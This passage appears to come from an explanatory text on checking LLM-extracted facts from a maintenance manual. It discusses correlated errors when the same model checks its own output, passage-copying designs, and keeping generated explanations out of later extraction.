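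Asking the same LLM to check the triple against the manual may not help, because it could overlook the liquids again for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose 24 of 1,000 triples are wrong. A checker that misses one error in ten would leave about 2, while an LLM that repeats six in ten of its own mistakes would leave about 14. Belouadah and colleagues found some evidence that related models interpret text in similar ways. Their judge models often misinterpreted harmless differences in wording, but this largely stopped when the judge and the writer came from the same model family. That similarity helped in their study, but it could be a drawback in checking triples if both models overlook the same column heading.

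In a safer design, a program copies the relevant passage from the manual, including its column headings, into the explanation, so the LLM never retypes or shortens it. The technician would then see both limits and could notice that the agent had used the one for water. A second LLM from another developer could check the triples, although it might make some of the same mistakes.

The written explanation can also become a source of false facts. If the technician files it with the maintenance notes, the LLM may later extract the 80 °C limit from it again. Correcting the original triple would then not be enough to remove the mistake. The system should therefore label every explanation as its own output and exclude it from later extraction.
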